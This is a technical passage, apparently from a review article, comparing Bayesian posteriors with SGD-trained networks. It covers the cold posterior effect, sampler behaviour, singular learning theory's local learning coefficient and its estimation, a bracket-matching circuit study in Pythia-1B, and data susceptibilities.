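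Peleg and Hein then varied the architecture. They attribute an effect to the architecture if it appears in both guessed and trained networks, and to SGD if it appears only in trained ones. Extra width made trained networks more accurate but mostly did not help guessed ones, and the chance that random weights would fit the data stayed constant. This contradicts the earlier finding that width improves guessed networks, which came from comparing networks with similar loss after dividing by the size of their weights. When Peleg and Hein divided by the network's sensitivity to its input instead, guessed networks with similar loss became less accurate as width grew. Extra depth made guessed networks worse and made trained ones worse or no better. It also reduced the chance of a random fit, so they attribute the harm to the architecture, at least for training sets this small.

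The size of the training set may explain much of the conflict with the function counts. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, the correlation between the two probabilities became much tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. This suggests that the optimiser matters most when there are few examples, as do Pakman's results for binary networks. But the two studies used different architectures and compared different quantities, and nobody has made an exact comparison on a large modern network.

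### Sampling a full-sized posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires neither infinitely wide networks nor tiny datasets, but it takes enormous computing power. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues ran it on 512 specialised processors to sample the weights of a 20-layer image classifier and a recurrent network for film reviews. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

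Much of this computation comes from the length of each move. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a move of length πσ/2 makes the new sample independent of the old one. Izmailov and colleagues used the prior's σ in this formula, arguing that the prior mostly determines the scale of the posterior in large networks. With σ = 0.2 and steps of 0.00001, one move takes about 31,000 gradient calculations over the whole dataset.

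The averaged predictions were better than those of standard training and deep ensembles. This shows that the proper posterior can predict well, but not that a typical sample resembles a trained network, since an average of many networks can be more accurate than any of them. The ensembles are a more relevant comparison because they consist of trained networks. Their predictive distribution differed from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's, but was about as close to it as SGLD's and closer than variational inference's. The sampled networks also generalised surprisingly poorly when the test data differed from the training data.

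### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Florian Wenzel and colleagues had found the opposite about prediction in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*. The proper posterior, at temperature T = 1, did worse than plain training. They sampled similar networks at different temperatures. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the averaged predictions improved markedly below T = 1/10, and even at T = 1/10,000 they were better than those of a single network trained by SGD. For film reviews, the best temperatures were about 0.01 to 0.2. They also found that earlier studies had often used cold posteriors, two of them by accident.

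A simple approximation shows how cold samples come to resemble trained networks. If the data tightly constrain k directions in weight space and the loss is roughly quadratic, the average training loss of a sample exceeds the minimum by

$$\frac{Tk}{2n}.$$

With 20,000 constrained directions and 50,000 examples, the excess loss is 0.2 at T = 1 and 0.02 at T = 1/10. A typical sample from the proper posterior (T = 1) fits the data noticeably worse than a network trained to a very low loss, and cooling removes most of the difference.

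If the data really came from the assumed prior and likelihood, T = 1 should predict best on average. Wenzel and colleagues checked this with artificial data drawn from the model. Both Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and their own sampler, which needs less computation, did best at T = 1, so a faulty sampler is an unlikely explanation for the effect. The remaining explanation is some mismatch between the model and the real data.

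The prior is one possible explanation for why cooling helps. A Gaussian prior on every weight may give high probability to functions that are unsuitable for photographs, and cooling would then help by giving the data more influence. Lorenzo Noci and colleagues found in 2021 that the effect was strongly linked to the prior. However, Izmailov and colleagues got similar performance from priors of different widths and shapes. Such changes may still be too small to matter, because the architecture largely determines which functions have high prior probability.

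Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2020 that the likelihood is wrong because the labels are curated. Benchmark datasets often keep only images on which several people agreed. If S people label an image independently and all choose y, the probability of that agreement is

$$p(y \mid x, w)^S,$$

which sharpens the likelihood as much as a temperature of 1/S would. Three labellers would justify T = 1/3. The explanation has more trouble with T = 1/100, which would need a hundred. Noci and colleagues could produce the effect by curating artificial data but did not find it in a real curated dataset.

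Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which makes it unclear how much evidence each photograph provides. Altered copies of the same photograph aren't independent evidence. If five copies were, counting the photograph once would understate its influence, and T = 1/5 would correct this. Seth Nabarro and colleagues (2022) built models with a valid likelihood for augmented images and still found a cold posterior effect, so a faulty treatment of the copies cannot be the only cause.

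Yijie Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that these mismatches matter only if they make the posterior underfit, meaning that it fits even the training data less well than it could. They prove that there is no cold posterior effect without underfitting. They also show that a cold posterior is a proper posterior for a different likelihood and prior. Their underfitting explanation unifies the other diagnoses without choosing between them, because a poor prior and a likelihood that is too weak can both cause underfitting.

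Researchers have not agreed on a single cause of the cold posterior effect. Noci and colleagues showed that curation, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce it alone, and they expected no simple fix. Recent work has turned to choosing the temperature. Kenyon Ng and colleagues (2025) estimate it from the data and note that the best temperature for prediction need not be the best for drawing conclusions about the model. Kobialka and colleagues (2026) wrote that researchers still question whether sampling suits Bayesian neural networks, even though several recent studies report better results with sampling than with variational methods. Cooling a posterior until it predicts well gives a better predictor, but it does not show that training selects networks in the proportions given by the cooled posterior.

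### Transitions in training and in the posterior

Even if training and the posterior end at the same solution, they may reach it differently. Training changes one network over time on a fixed dataset. The posterior instead changes as the number of examples n grows, and its mass can shift abruptly from one region of weights to another.

Zhongtian Chen and colleagues compared the two in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions to hold them. Their network compresses its inputs into a few hidden values and tries to reconstruct them:

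$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

With two hidden values, each input has two weights in W, which one can draw as an arrow in the plane. In some solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. With six inputs, for example, five arrows may form a pentagon while the sixth has almost zero length, so the network represents that input poorly. If the arrows form a hexagon instead, the network represents all six inputs.

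The posterior's preference between such arrangements follows from an approximation for the mass of a region:

$$-\log P(\text{region} \mid D) \approx nL + \lambda \log n + \text{const}.$$

Here L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is its local learning coefficient, which is larger when the volume of low-loss weights shrinks faster as the allowed loss is reduced. Suppose region A has L = 0.10 and λ = 2, and region B has L = 0.09 and λ = 6. Ignoring the constants, A has more posterior mass with fewer than about 3,200 examples, and B has more with a larger number. The posteriors for 3,000 and 4,000 examples are different distributions, and the change from one to the other doesn't involve any weights moving from A to B.

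Gradient descent has to follow a path, so whether it goes from A to B depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the slopes in between. It can stay near A indefinitely if A is a local minimum. Chen and colleagues found that the same polygons governed both how the posterior changed as n grew and the course of SGD. In both cases, learning tended to move from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity.

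They conjecture that transitions during training have counterparts in the posterior. Under the formula, training that moved to a region with both lower loss and lower λ would be a counterexample, because the posterior would favour that region at every large n and have no corresponding transition. They don't conjecture the converse, since the posterior can shift its mass between regions that no training path connects. A toy model with two hidden values is limited evidence for larger networks, and the order in which a posterior favours solutions doesn't establish the order in which a network learned them.

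### Why a sampling chain stays in one copy

Samplers also follow paths, so they face a similar problem with the many equivalent copies of each solution. Rügamer argues that a single chain will almost surely remain in one ordering of the neurons, provided that its updates treat all neurons alike and change smoothly with the weights. Take two neurons with one weight each, and let d be the difference between the weights. If d = 0, both neurons receive the same update. If d is not zero, smoothness limits the difference between their updates to K|d| for some constant K. After a step of size η the new difference d′ satisfies

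$$|d' - d| \le \eta K |d|.$$

When ηK is below 1, d keeps its sign, so the neurons never change order.

The argument is incomplete for real networks. Neurons with two or more weights can trade places by moving around each other without coinciding. Samplers also add separate noise to each neuron, so even identical neurons receive different updates. An exact sampler would visit every copy if it ran for long enough. In practice, the low density between copies probably keeps chains in place. If every route between two copies raises the average loss by 0.01 on 10,000 examples, the likelihood along the way falls by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

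Experiments support confinement better than the proof does. Rügamer counted changes of order in small ReLU networks sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The expected number of changes was below one per chain in every setting. Results for SGLD were similar. But confinement is not universal, since van Meegen and Sompolinsky saw first-layer neurons exchange roles during sampling in networks with two hidden layers.

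Staying in one copy does little harm to predictions, because the other copies would give exactly the same predictions. Izmailov and colleagues measured agreement between chains with the standard convergence statistic, which is close to 1 when chains agree. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews, but very large for some individual weights. With a fixed computing budget, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one.

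Chains that agree in their predictions may still have missed some mechanisms. Running many chains from different starting points covers more of the possibilities, and recent samplers do this with less computation. They usually start from the weights of an already trained network. Emanuel Sommer and colleagues (2025) combined such starts with microcanonical Langevin sampling, which moves at constant speed and randomises only the direction. They reported that it was up to ten times faster than the No-U-Turn Sampler. Kobialka and colleagues add that, under certain assumptions, this kind of sampler stays efficient as the number of weights grows.

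Starting the chains from trained networks makes it harder to tell whether training resembles sampling. If the chains stay near their starting points, their samples will resemble trained networks whether or not such networks are typical of the posterior. The chains that Izmailov and colleagues ran from random starting weights provide a more independent test.

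## What the local learning coefficient reveals about a trained network

Sorting, aligning and averaging are meant to remove the effect of equivalent weight settings. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, measures the shape of the region these settings form. A statistical model is singular if different weights can give the same predictions, or if some small change in the weights has no first-order effect on the predictions. Neural networks meet both conditions. The theory's main quantity is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights around one solution. Several research groups now use it to study what trained networks have learned.

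### A coefficient defined by volume

Let w* be a local minimum of L, which here means the average loss over the whole data distribution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε approaches zero, the volume follows the law

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\, \epsilon^{\lambda} \left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ equals d/2. Each direction that the data do not constrain lowers λ.

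*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates the law with two weights, u and v, and an excess loss of (u + v)². The low-loss settings form a strip along the line u = −v, whose width is proportional to √ε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the strip's area ten times smaller, so λ is 1/2. If the excess loss were u² + v², the low-loss region would be a disc, and the same change in ε would make its area 100 times smaller, so λ would be 1. The coefficient is lower in the first case because the data determine only the sum of the two weights.

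The two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x behaves similarly. If the true slope is 1, the excess loss is proportional to (w₁w₂ − 1)², and the low-loss settings form a thin band around a hyperbola. The band's width is again proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the true slope is 0, the solutions are the two axes, which cross at the origin. For an excess loss of w₁²w₂² and weights between −1 and 1, the low-loss area is

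$$4\sqrt{\epsilon}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right).$$

The coefficient is still 1/2, but the crossing adds a logarithm and raises the multiplicity to 2. Every second derivative of the loss is zero at the origin, so an analysis of curvature would show no constrained direction, even though the constraint affects the volume. A single constrained direction can also have zero curvature, as when the loss rises only as u⁴, which contributes 1/4 to λ.

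A smooth, invertible change to the weights does not affect λ if it leaves the function unchanged. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore have the same λ, as do two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. Few other statistics of the weights have this property. However, λ still depends on the weights as well as the function, because two weight settings can compute the same function but have neighbourhoods of different shapes.

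### How the coefficient affects the posterior

The coefficient affects the posterior because n examples can only distinguish weight settings whose losses differ by more than about 1/n. The posterior mass near a solution with loss L is therefore roughly proportional to

$$e^{-nL}\, V(1/n) \approx e^{-nL}\, n^{-\lambda}.$$

The negative logarithm of this mass is the free energy, which gives the formula nL + λ log n that Chen and colleagues used to study superposition.

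If one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than another's but a coefficient 10 higher, the posterior gives it more probability once the number of examples, n, exceeds about 117,000. At that point, 0.001n equals 10 log n. This approximation ignores constants, and a constant difference of 10 would move the threshold by about 11,000 examples.

The term λ log n can also be read as the length of a message. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, consider a sender and a receiver who share an architecture. The sender first describes a network and then uses its predictions to encode the data. They prove that, under certain conditions, some code exceeds the best possible length by only

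$$\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

plus a bounded amount. Fewer constraints on the weights mean that the sender can describe them less precisely. The expected error of Bayesian predictions on new data, measured from the best achievable, is also about λ/n for large n. Their theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent the true distribution exactly.

### Skalse's criticism

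Joar Skalse argued in his 2023 essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A low coefficient means that many nearby weight settings give almost the same predictions, but the function need not be simple in the ordinary sense or resemble the patterns in real data.

Two models of a straight line, a + b³x and a³ + bx, show the problem. Each can represent every straight line in exactly one way. If the inputs average zero, errors in the intercept and slope contribute separately to the loss. An intercept or slope of exactly zero contributes 1/6 to λ if the model cubes the corresponding weight, because the loss then rises as the sixth power of that weight. In all other cases, the intercept or slope contributes 1/2.

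| True line | λ for a + b³x | λ for a³ + bx |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| y = x | 1 | 2/3 |

The first model learns the constant line with less error than the second does, while the second is better at learning the line through the origin. Singular learning theory describes both models correctly, but it gives no reason to expect constant lines in real data more often than lines through the origin. An explanation of why neural networks generalise has to show that the functions they represent with low local learning coefficients resemble those found in real data, and the evidence for this must come from outside the theory.

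Researchers in the field have since partly conceded this. Urdshals and colleagues call a hypothesis simple relative to the model's "own implicit bias", which leaves open whether that bias suits the data. They also say that there are mature explanations for how the posterior changes as data accumulate, but that the corresponding observations about gradient descent are still empirical. Researchers who use λ to study one trained network can accept Skalse's point, since they need λ to track something about the network's computation, not to explain why the network does well on new data.

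### Whether the posterior can distinguish algorithms

Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, make the most ambitious case that this geometry reflects computation. They replace neural networks with Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A universal machine takes any such table as coded input and runs it. Murfet and Troiani add noise to the code by replacing each entry with a probability distribution over symbols, so the universal machine may read the wrong symbol. This turns the discrete set of programs into a continuous space with a likelihood and a posterior, in which ordinary programs are points.

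The learning task is to find a program that gives the right yes-or-no answer for each string in a finite set. For entry i of the code, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of that entry makes the answer wrong on the string x. Murfet and Troiani prove that at a correct program

$$\frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\, \partial w_j} = E_x\left[g_i(x)\, g_j(x)\right],$$

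where H is a polynomial with the same local geometry as the loss. Suppose that entry i matters only for strings that begin with A, and entry j only for strings that begin with B. For every string, at least one of gᵢ and gⱼ is zero, so this second derivative is zero too. A program that handles the two kinds of string separately therefore has a matrix of second derivatives that splits into blocks.

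Higher derivatives depend on combinations of several misreadings. If a program corrects errors as it runs, many of the low-order terms vanish, which gives an upper bound on λ. In a simplified example, two programs read three entries with misreading probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃, and both compute the same function when no entry is misread. Any misreading makes the first program's answer wrong, so its chance of a wrong answer is about w₁ + w₂ + w₃. The second program is still correct after any single misreading, so its chance is about w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃. If the loss is proportional to the square of that chance, λ is 3/2 for the first program and 3/4 for the second.

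This is consistent with the rule that data cannot change the relative probability of mechanisms that share a function, because the relative density of the two exact programs stays the same. But each program is surrounded by noisy versions that compute slightly different functions, and the data rule out more of the versions around the fragile program. The posterior mass around the tolerant program therefore grows by a factor of about n^(3/4) relative to the mass around the fragile one. With n = 10,000 examples, that factor is 1,000, ignoring constants.

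Murfet and Troiani call the resulting view structural Bayesianism. It holds that standard Bayesian model selection favours good internal structure as well as good predictions. They prove the link between the geometry and the effects of errors for their noisy Turing machines. Their broader claim that the geometry reflects internal structure rests on several worked examples, because there is no general definition of a program's internal structure to test it against. They offer the theory as some justification for studying neural networks in the same way, but they do not prove that a network's posterior separates its possible algorithms. Even where it does, many different algorithms could share the same λ, so an analyst could not identify the algorithm from λ alone.

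### Stages of training and the roles of attention heads

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers, one that learned to predict text and one that learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. The researchers divided training into stages at points where the curve of λ levelled off, then compared the stages with changes in behaviour. In the text model, the stages roughly matched a progression from predicting common pairs of words to continuing patterns that had appeared earlier in the text. A coefficient for the whole model can suggest when to look for a change, but it can't identify which component changed.

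In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), George Wang and colleagues defined a refined coefficient that lets only one component's weights vary. An analyst can also choose the data used to measure the loss. In a small transformer with two layers of attention heads, the coefficient followed different curves during training for heads with different roles, such as attending to the previous word or continuing a repeated pattern. Other methods had already established what those heads did, so the experiment showed that the coefficient could recover known roles. Later studies have added susceptibilities, which measure how posterior averages respond to changes in the data.

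The local learning coefficients of separate components do not add up to the coefficient of the whole. For the loss (u + v)², each weight alone has a learning coefficient of 1/2, because changing either one changes the sum, but the pair's coefficient is also 1/2. Freezing part of a network can also create a degeneracy that the whole does not have. Ji and colleagues give the example of an excess loss (y + x²)², which has a learning coefficient of 1/2. If y is fixed at zero, the loss becomes x⁴, and the learning coefficient for x is 1/4.

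### The sampling estimator

Calculating λ exactly is impossible for most networks, so researchers estimate it from samples of a localised posterior. The standard estimator is

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\left(E[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right),$$

where the average is over the samples. In a direction where the loss is quadratic and the data dominate the pull towards w*, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), however steep the curve. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, so the estimator counts constrained directions and halves the total.

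If the pull has strength γ and the loss has curvature μᵢ in direction i, the estimate for a quadratic loss becomes

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i + \gamma}.$$

The estimate is half the effective number of parameters that David MacKay defined in 1992. A direction with little curvature now counts for less than 1/2, so the estimate depends on the units of the weights and loses the invariance that makes λ attractive. In the two-weight network with slope 1 and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the curvature in the steep direction is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). If nβ equals γ, the estimate is 0.33 at the first point and 0.50 at the second, although the true coefficient is 1/2 at both.

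A good estimate is guaranteed only under conditions that are rarely met in practice. Watanabe's theorem, which makes the estimator unbiased for large n, requires β to be proportional to 1/log n and the samples to stay within a bounded neighbourhood. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that a Gaussian pull does not ensure the second condition. Urdshals and colleagues call 1/log n the only principled temperature setting but found it too small for stable estimates. They also found that the estimate changes with β, although the factor nβ should cancel this effect. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* partly explains this by proving that the temperature acts like a resolution setting on the loss. Urdshals and colleagues therefore keep β fixed and compare checkpoints of one model, assuming that the distortion is similar at each.

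Their own estimates are implausible as absolute values. For Pythia language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, nearly all the estimates were in the hundreds. The settings may be partly responsible. Under the quadratic formula with nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction of curvature 10 contributes 1/4, while one of curvature 0.1 contributes only 0.005. A network could have millions of weakly constrained directions that barely affect the result. The sampling chains also had only 100 or 200 steps, and one estimate for the largest model still took about 3.5 hours on an H200 processor.

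Estimates can be negative, which is impossible for λ itself. This happens when w* is not a minimum of the loss and the samples include nearby points with lower loss. For example, if the loss is ½(u − 1)², the samples are centred on u = 0, and nβ and γ are both 10, the estimate is −3.5, although the true coefficient at the minimum is 1/2. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how far the predictions move from those of the trained network. That distance is zero at w* and is never negative.

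Sampling chains may also travel too far to describe the network. Ji and colleagues ran standard SGLD chains on single components of Pythia-1B, and the chains moved each weight by several times its typical size. For an attention head, they ran 160 steps with a step size of 0.000025, over which the added noise alone would move a weight by about 0.06. The pull towards the starting point was so weak (γ = 0.012) that a weight with no other constraint would need millions of steps to reach its long-run distribution. In 90% of these runs, the loss was still rising during the last 60 steps.

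Increasing the pull does not solve this problem. Ji and colleagues found that a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions left only the Gaussian distribution around w*, with almost no influence from the loss. Their estimates were also typically 1.9 times as large when they averaged only the last 60 steps of each run instead of the whole run. The ranking of the components hardly changed (the correlation between the two versions was 0.99), so comparisons within one set of runs are more reliable than the estimates themselves.

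### Checking the estimates

Deep linear networks are one of the few cases where estimates of the learning coefficient λ can be checked against exact values, which Miki Aoyagi calculated in 2024. If every weight matrix is d × d and the target matrix is invertible, the data impose d² independent constraints on the product of the matrices, so λ is d²/2 for any number of layers. With ten layers and d = 100, the network has 100,000 weights but λ is 5,000, a tenth of what it would be if the data constrained every weight independently. Hitchcock and Hoogland used such networks to compare five samplers. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each weight, as the optimiser RMSProp does. This is good evidence that the estimator can work, but a linear network's loss may be much easier to sample than a language model's.

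For language models, Urdshals and colleagues compared λ with compressibility. They rounded the weights to a limited number of values and found the smallest number that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. If a solution has a small coefficient, its low-loss region is large and coarse rounding should do less harm. A heuristic calculation gives the number of bits needed per weight as

$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

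for an allowed loss increase of ε. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, the number of rounding values increased almost linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of at least 0.98.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Both quantities tended to rise during training, and plotting the number of values against the training step gave similar curves. The formula also predicts linear growth in the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, rather than in the number of values itself. The sizes also disagree. An estimate of 500 for 6.9 billion weights would imply less than a millionth of a bit per weight at ε = 0.5, which is too few for any rounding scheme to work. Among other forms of compression, replacing weight matrices with smaller factors mostly followed the expected pattern, but the curve for the largest model flattened late in training. The results from removing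 attention heads were too irregular to compare with λ. The experiment supports using the estimates to order checkpoints of one model, but not treating them as measurements of λ.

### A test against a known circuit

Earlier studies of large language models had no independently identified mechanism to compare with the estimates. Ji and colleagues supplied one by studying how Pythia-1B matches brackets, a task in which the model reads strings such as ( [ ] ) and must close the most recently opened bracket. The correct algorithm is known, so they could check every intermediate quantity, such as nesting depth. At the end of training, the model's top prediction was the right closing bracket at 59.5% of scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations. Among the four kinds of closing bracket, it ranked the right one first in 86% of cases.

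Ji and colleagues identified the circuit using only interventions, not geometry. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block of ordinary neurons), for a total of 144 components. They assigned 26 of these to five stages, which encode the brackets, track which ones are open, find the type that needs closing, choose the matching bracket and shape the final prediction. As a check, they removed the part of the components' output that encoded the open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it near 60%.

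#### Measuring the geometry nearby

They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at all 154 released training checkpoints. To keep the samples close, they drew random changes to one component at a time, with a standard deviation r in units of the typical weight in each matrix. They accepted a change only if it barely affected the predictions, with an average KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats and a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points. At r = 0.025, every sample passed for 99.96% of the component-checkpoint pairs they examined, compared with only 52% at r = 0.2.

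Within this region, the coefficient lost its theoretical advantage over curvature. The Fisher information matrix gives the quadratic part of the loss around the trained weights, and at r = 0.025 it predicted the average change to within 0.04%. The next term in the expansion, which depends on the fourth power of the change, accounted for about 0.03% of the estimate at the highest setting where Ji and colleagues measured it directly. The measurements showed no sign that degenerate points, such as the origin of the two-weight network, mattered at this scale, and those points are the reason to prefer λ to curvature.

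The estimates also did not converge to a particular value of λ. As Ji and colleagues raised the inverse temperature, the quadratic part of the estimate included directions with less and less curvature. Their count of constrained directions grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in inverse temperature, and faster at the highest settings, instead of eventually leveling off as a true count would. It kept growing because no gap in the curvatures separated constrained directions from free ones. When they tried to sample directly at very high inverse temperatures, many chains failed convergence tests. The number of constrained directions in a component of this model therefore depends on the chosen resolution.

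#### Comparing the geometry with interventions

Ji and colleagues mainly tested whether a component's geometry changed when its causal importance did. They measured importance by setting the component's output to zero and recording how much the predictions changed. They compared this effect with three geometric quantities. The Fisher trace is the sum of the curvature over all of the component's weights. The high-temperature count is the local learning coefficient estimate at a high temperature, where it approximates the number of constrained directions. The gain Fisher is the curvature when one scales the component's whole output.

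For each component, they calculated the rank correlation between changes in its geometry and changes in its importance from one checkpoint to the next, adjusting for loss, the size of the weights and the training step. They then repeated the calculation with the importance of other components to see how much of the association was specific to the component. The table gives the medians.

| Geometric quantity | Component's own importance | Typical component's importance | Random other component's importance |
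|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| High-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.51 with component importance. The correlation was positive for 97% of components, and an independent set of strings gave similar results. But a component's trace followed the typical component's importance almost as closely as its own. The trace mostly reflected a trend shared across the model, so it could show when bracket matching was changing but not which components were responsible.

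A component's Fisher trace can also change when its own weights don't. Ji and colleagues combined weights from neighbouring checkpoints to separate the causes. A component's own weights accounted for 21% of the changes in its trace, the layers that supplied its input for 35%, and the rest of the model, mainly the layers that used its output, for 44%. The trace rose late in training because the inputs changed, and changes in the components' own weights would have lowered it slightly.

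The gain Fisher was far more specific, which is not surprising. Setting a component's output to zero is an extreme form of scaling it, so the two measurements are closely related. After Ji and colleagues adjusted for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace's correlation fell to 0.07.

The high-temperature count comes closest to the original idea of λ, but it tracked importance worst where the mechanism was known. Its correlation with importance was 0.47 for components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. A count can miss growth in a role that a component already has. Suppose an output is sθ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, with θ trained to 1. The loss is ½s²(θ − 1)², so λ is 1/2 for every nonzero s. But setting θ to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which is 0.5 for s = 1 and 50 for s = 10. Ji and colleagues conclude that circuit components became more important mainly by acting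 more strongly along directions that were already constrained.

Redundancy also limits what the geometry of single components can show. In the first layer, the eight attention heads could compensate for one another, so removing all of them did far more damage than expected from removing each one alone. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of their separate effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing them together. The function a + b − ab, trained to a = b = 1, has the same kind of redundancy. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. If u and v are the changes in the two weights, the squared error is u²v², the same loss as in the two-weight network with slope 0. The pair has a coefficient of 1/2, even though each weight alone has a coefficient of zero.

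Ji and colleagues measured how changing one component in a pair altered the network's response to the other. This interaction correlated with the extra effect of removing both components at about 0.15 for pairs from the circuit and about 0.05 for control pairs. The association was weak but recurred in three independent sets of strings.

#### What the standard sampler measured

The samples behind the standard SGLD estimates left the region where predictions are preserved, and these estimates behaved differently from the local measurements. They correlated with the fourth-order part of the loss (correlation 0.50) but not with the Fisher trace or the gain Fisher. This part was mostly a trend shared across components and did not identify the important ones.

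The SGLD estimates rose as the model learned to represent the distance to the last open bracket, with a correlation of about 0.7 over all of training. The correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was only about 0.05. Two quantities that drift upwards can produce this pattern without changing at the same moments, so similar curves are weak evidence that the estimate detects when a mechanism forms.

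Ji and colleagues studied one model, mainly on one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, estimates of λ from a separate sampling method ranked the 144 components in much the same order as their causal importance did, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, for which Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit.

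## How the posterior's response to data reveals structure

The local learning coefficient gives each component one number, which can't show what kind of text the component handles. A related group of methods makes a small change to the data and calculates how posterior averages respond. If extra weight on repeated phrases changes the average for one attention head but barely changes the average for another, the two heads probably have different roles. Physicists similarly measure how a material responds to a small change, such as a weak magnetic field, and call the size of the response a susceptibility. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to neural networks.

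### From a derivative to a covariance

Let q be the training distribution, and replace a small share h of it with another distribution q′, such as computer code:

$$q_h = (1 - h)\,q + h\,q'.$$

The average loss at weights w is then L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. The tempered posterior for the mixture is

$$p_h(w) \propto p(w) \exp\left(-n\beta\left[L(w) + h\,\Delta L(w)\right]\right).$$

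An observable is any function φ(w) of the weights. Its posterior average ⟨φ⟩ is a ratio of two integrals, one with φ in it and one without. Differentiating the exponential with respect to h multiplies the contents of both integrals by −nβΔL(w), and the quotient rule then gives

$$\left.\frac{d\langle \phi \rangle_h}{dh}\right|_{h=0} = -n\beta\left(\langle \phi\,\Delta L \rangle - \langle \phi \rangle \langle \Delta L \rangle\right).$$

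The bracket on the right is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Baker and colleagues divide by nβ and define the susceptibility as

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\left.\frac{d\langle \phi \rangle_h}{dh}\right|_{h=0} = -\operatorname{Cov}[\phi, \Delta L].$$

The covariance involves only the original posterior, so one can use samples from that posterior to predict its response to many different changes in the data without training or sampling again. A retrained network may respond differently than the posterior does.

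Suppose four posterior samples differ only in the weights of one attention head. The trained network has an average loss of 2.0, and φ is the rise in average loss above that value. A, B and C are three tokens (words or pieces of words), each in a particular context.

| Sample | Average loss | φ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
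| 3 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

For token A, ΔL is −1.0, −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4. The average of φΔL is −0.08, and the product of the averages of φ and ΔL is 0.15 × (−0.7) = −0.105. The covariance is therefore 0.025, and the susceptibility is −0.025. The same calculation gives susceptibilities of +0.0125 for B and +0.025 for C.

We can check the value for A directly. With nβ = 30, giving A an extra 1% of the data multiplies each sample's probability by a factor proportional to exp(−0.3ΔL). The average of φ falls from 0.15 to 0.1425, which matches the formula's predicted change of 30 × 0.01 × (−0.025) = −0.0075.

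### Reading the sign of a head's response

The example uses the same observable as Baker and colleagues. They hold every weight outside a chosen component at its trained value and let φ be the rise in average loss as the component's weights vary. The average of φ, multiplied by nβ, is the usual estimate of the component's learning coefficient, so the susceptibility is closely related to how fast this coefficient changes with the data.

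A negative susceptibility means that changes to the head that raise the average loss tend to raise the token's loss even more. Baker and colleagues say the head "expresses" such a token, meaning that the head helps predict it. They read a positive value as a sign that the head suppresses the token, making it less likely, perhaps by favouring an alternative.

These labels suit A and C but not B. The head has no effect on B, yet B has a positive susceptibility because its loss stays the same while the average token's loss rises. A positive value may therefore simply mean that a token depends on the head less than the average token does. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's mean susceptibility before their analysis, but this also compares each token with the average, so the ambiguity remains.

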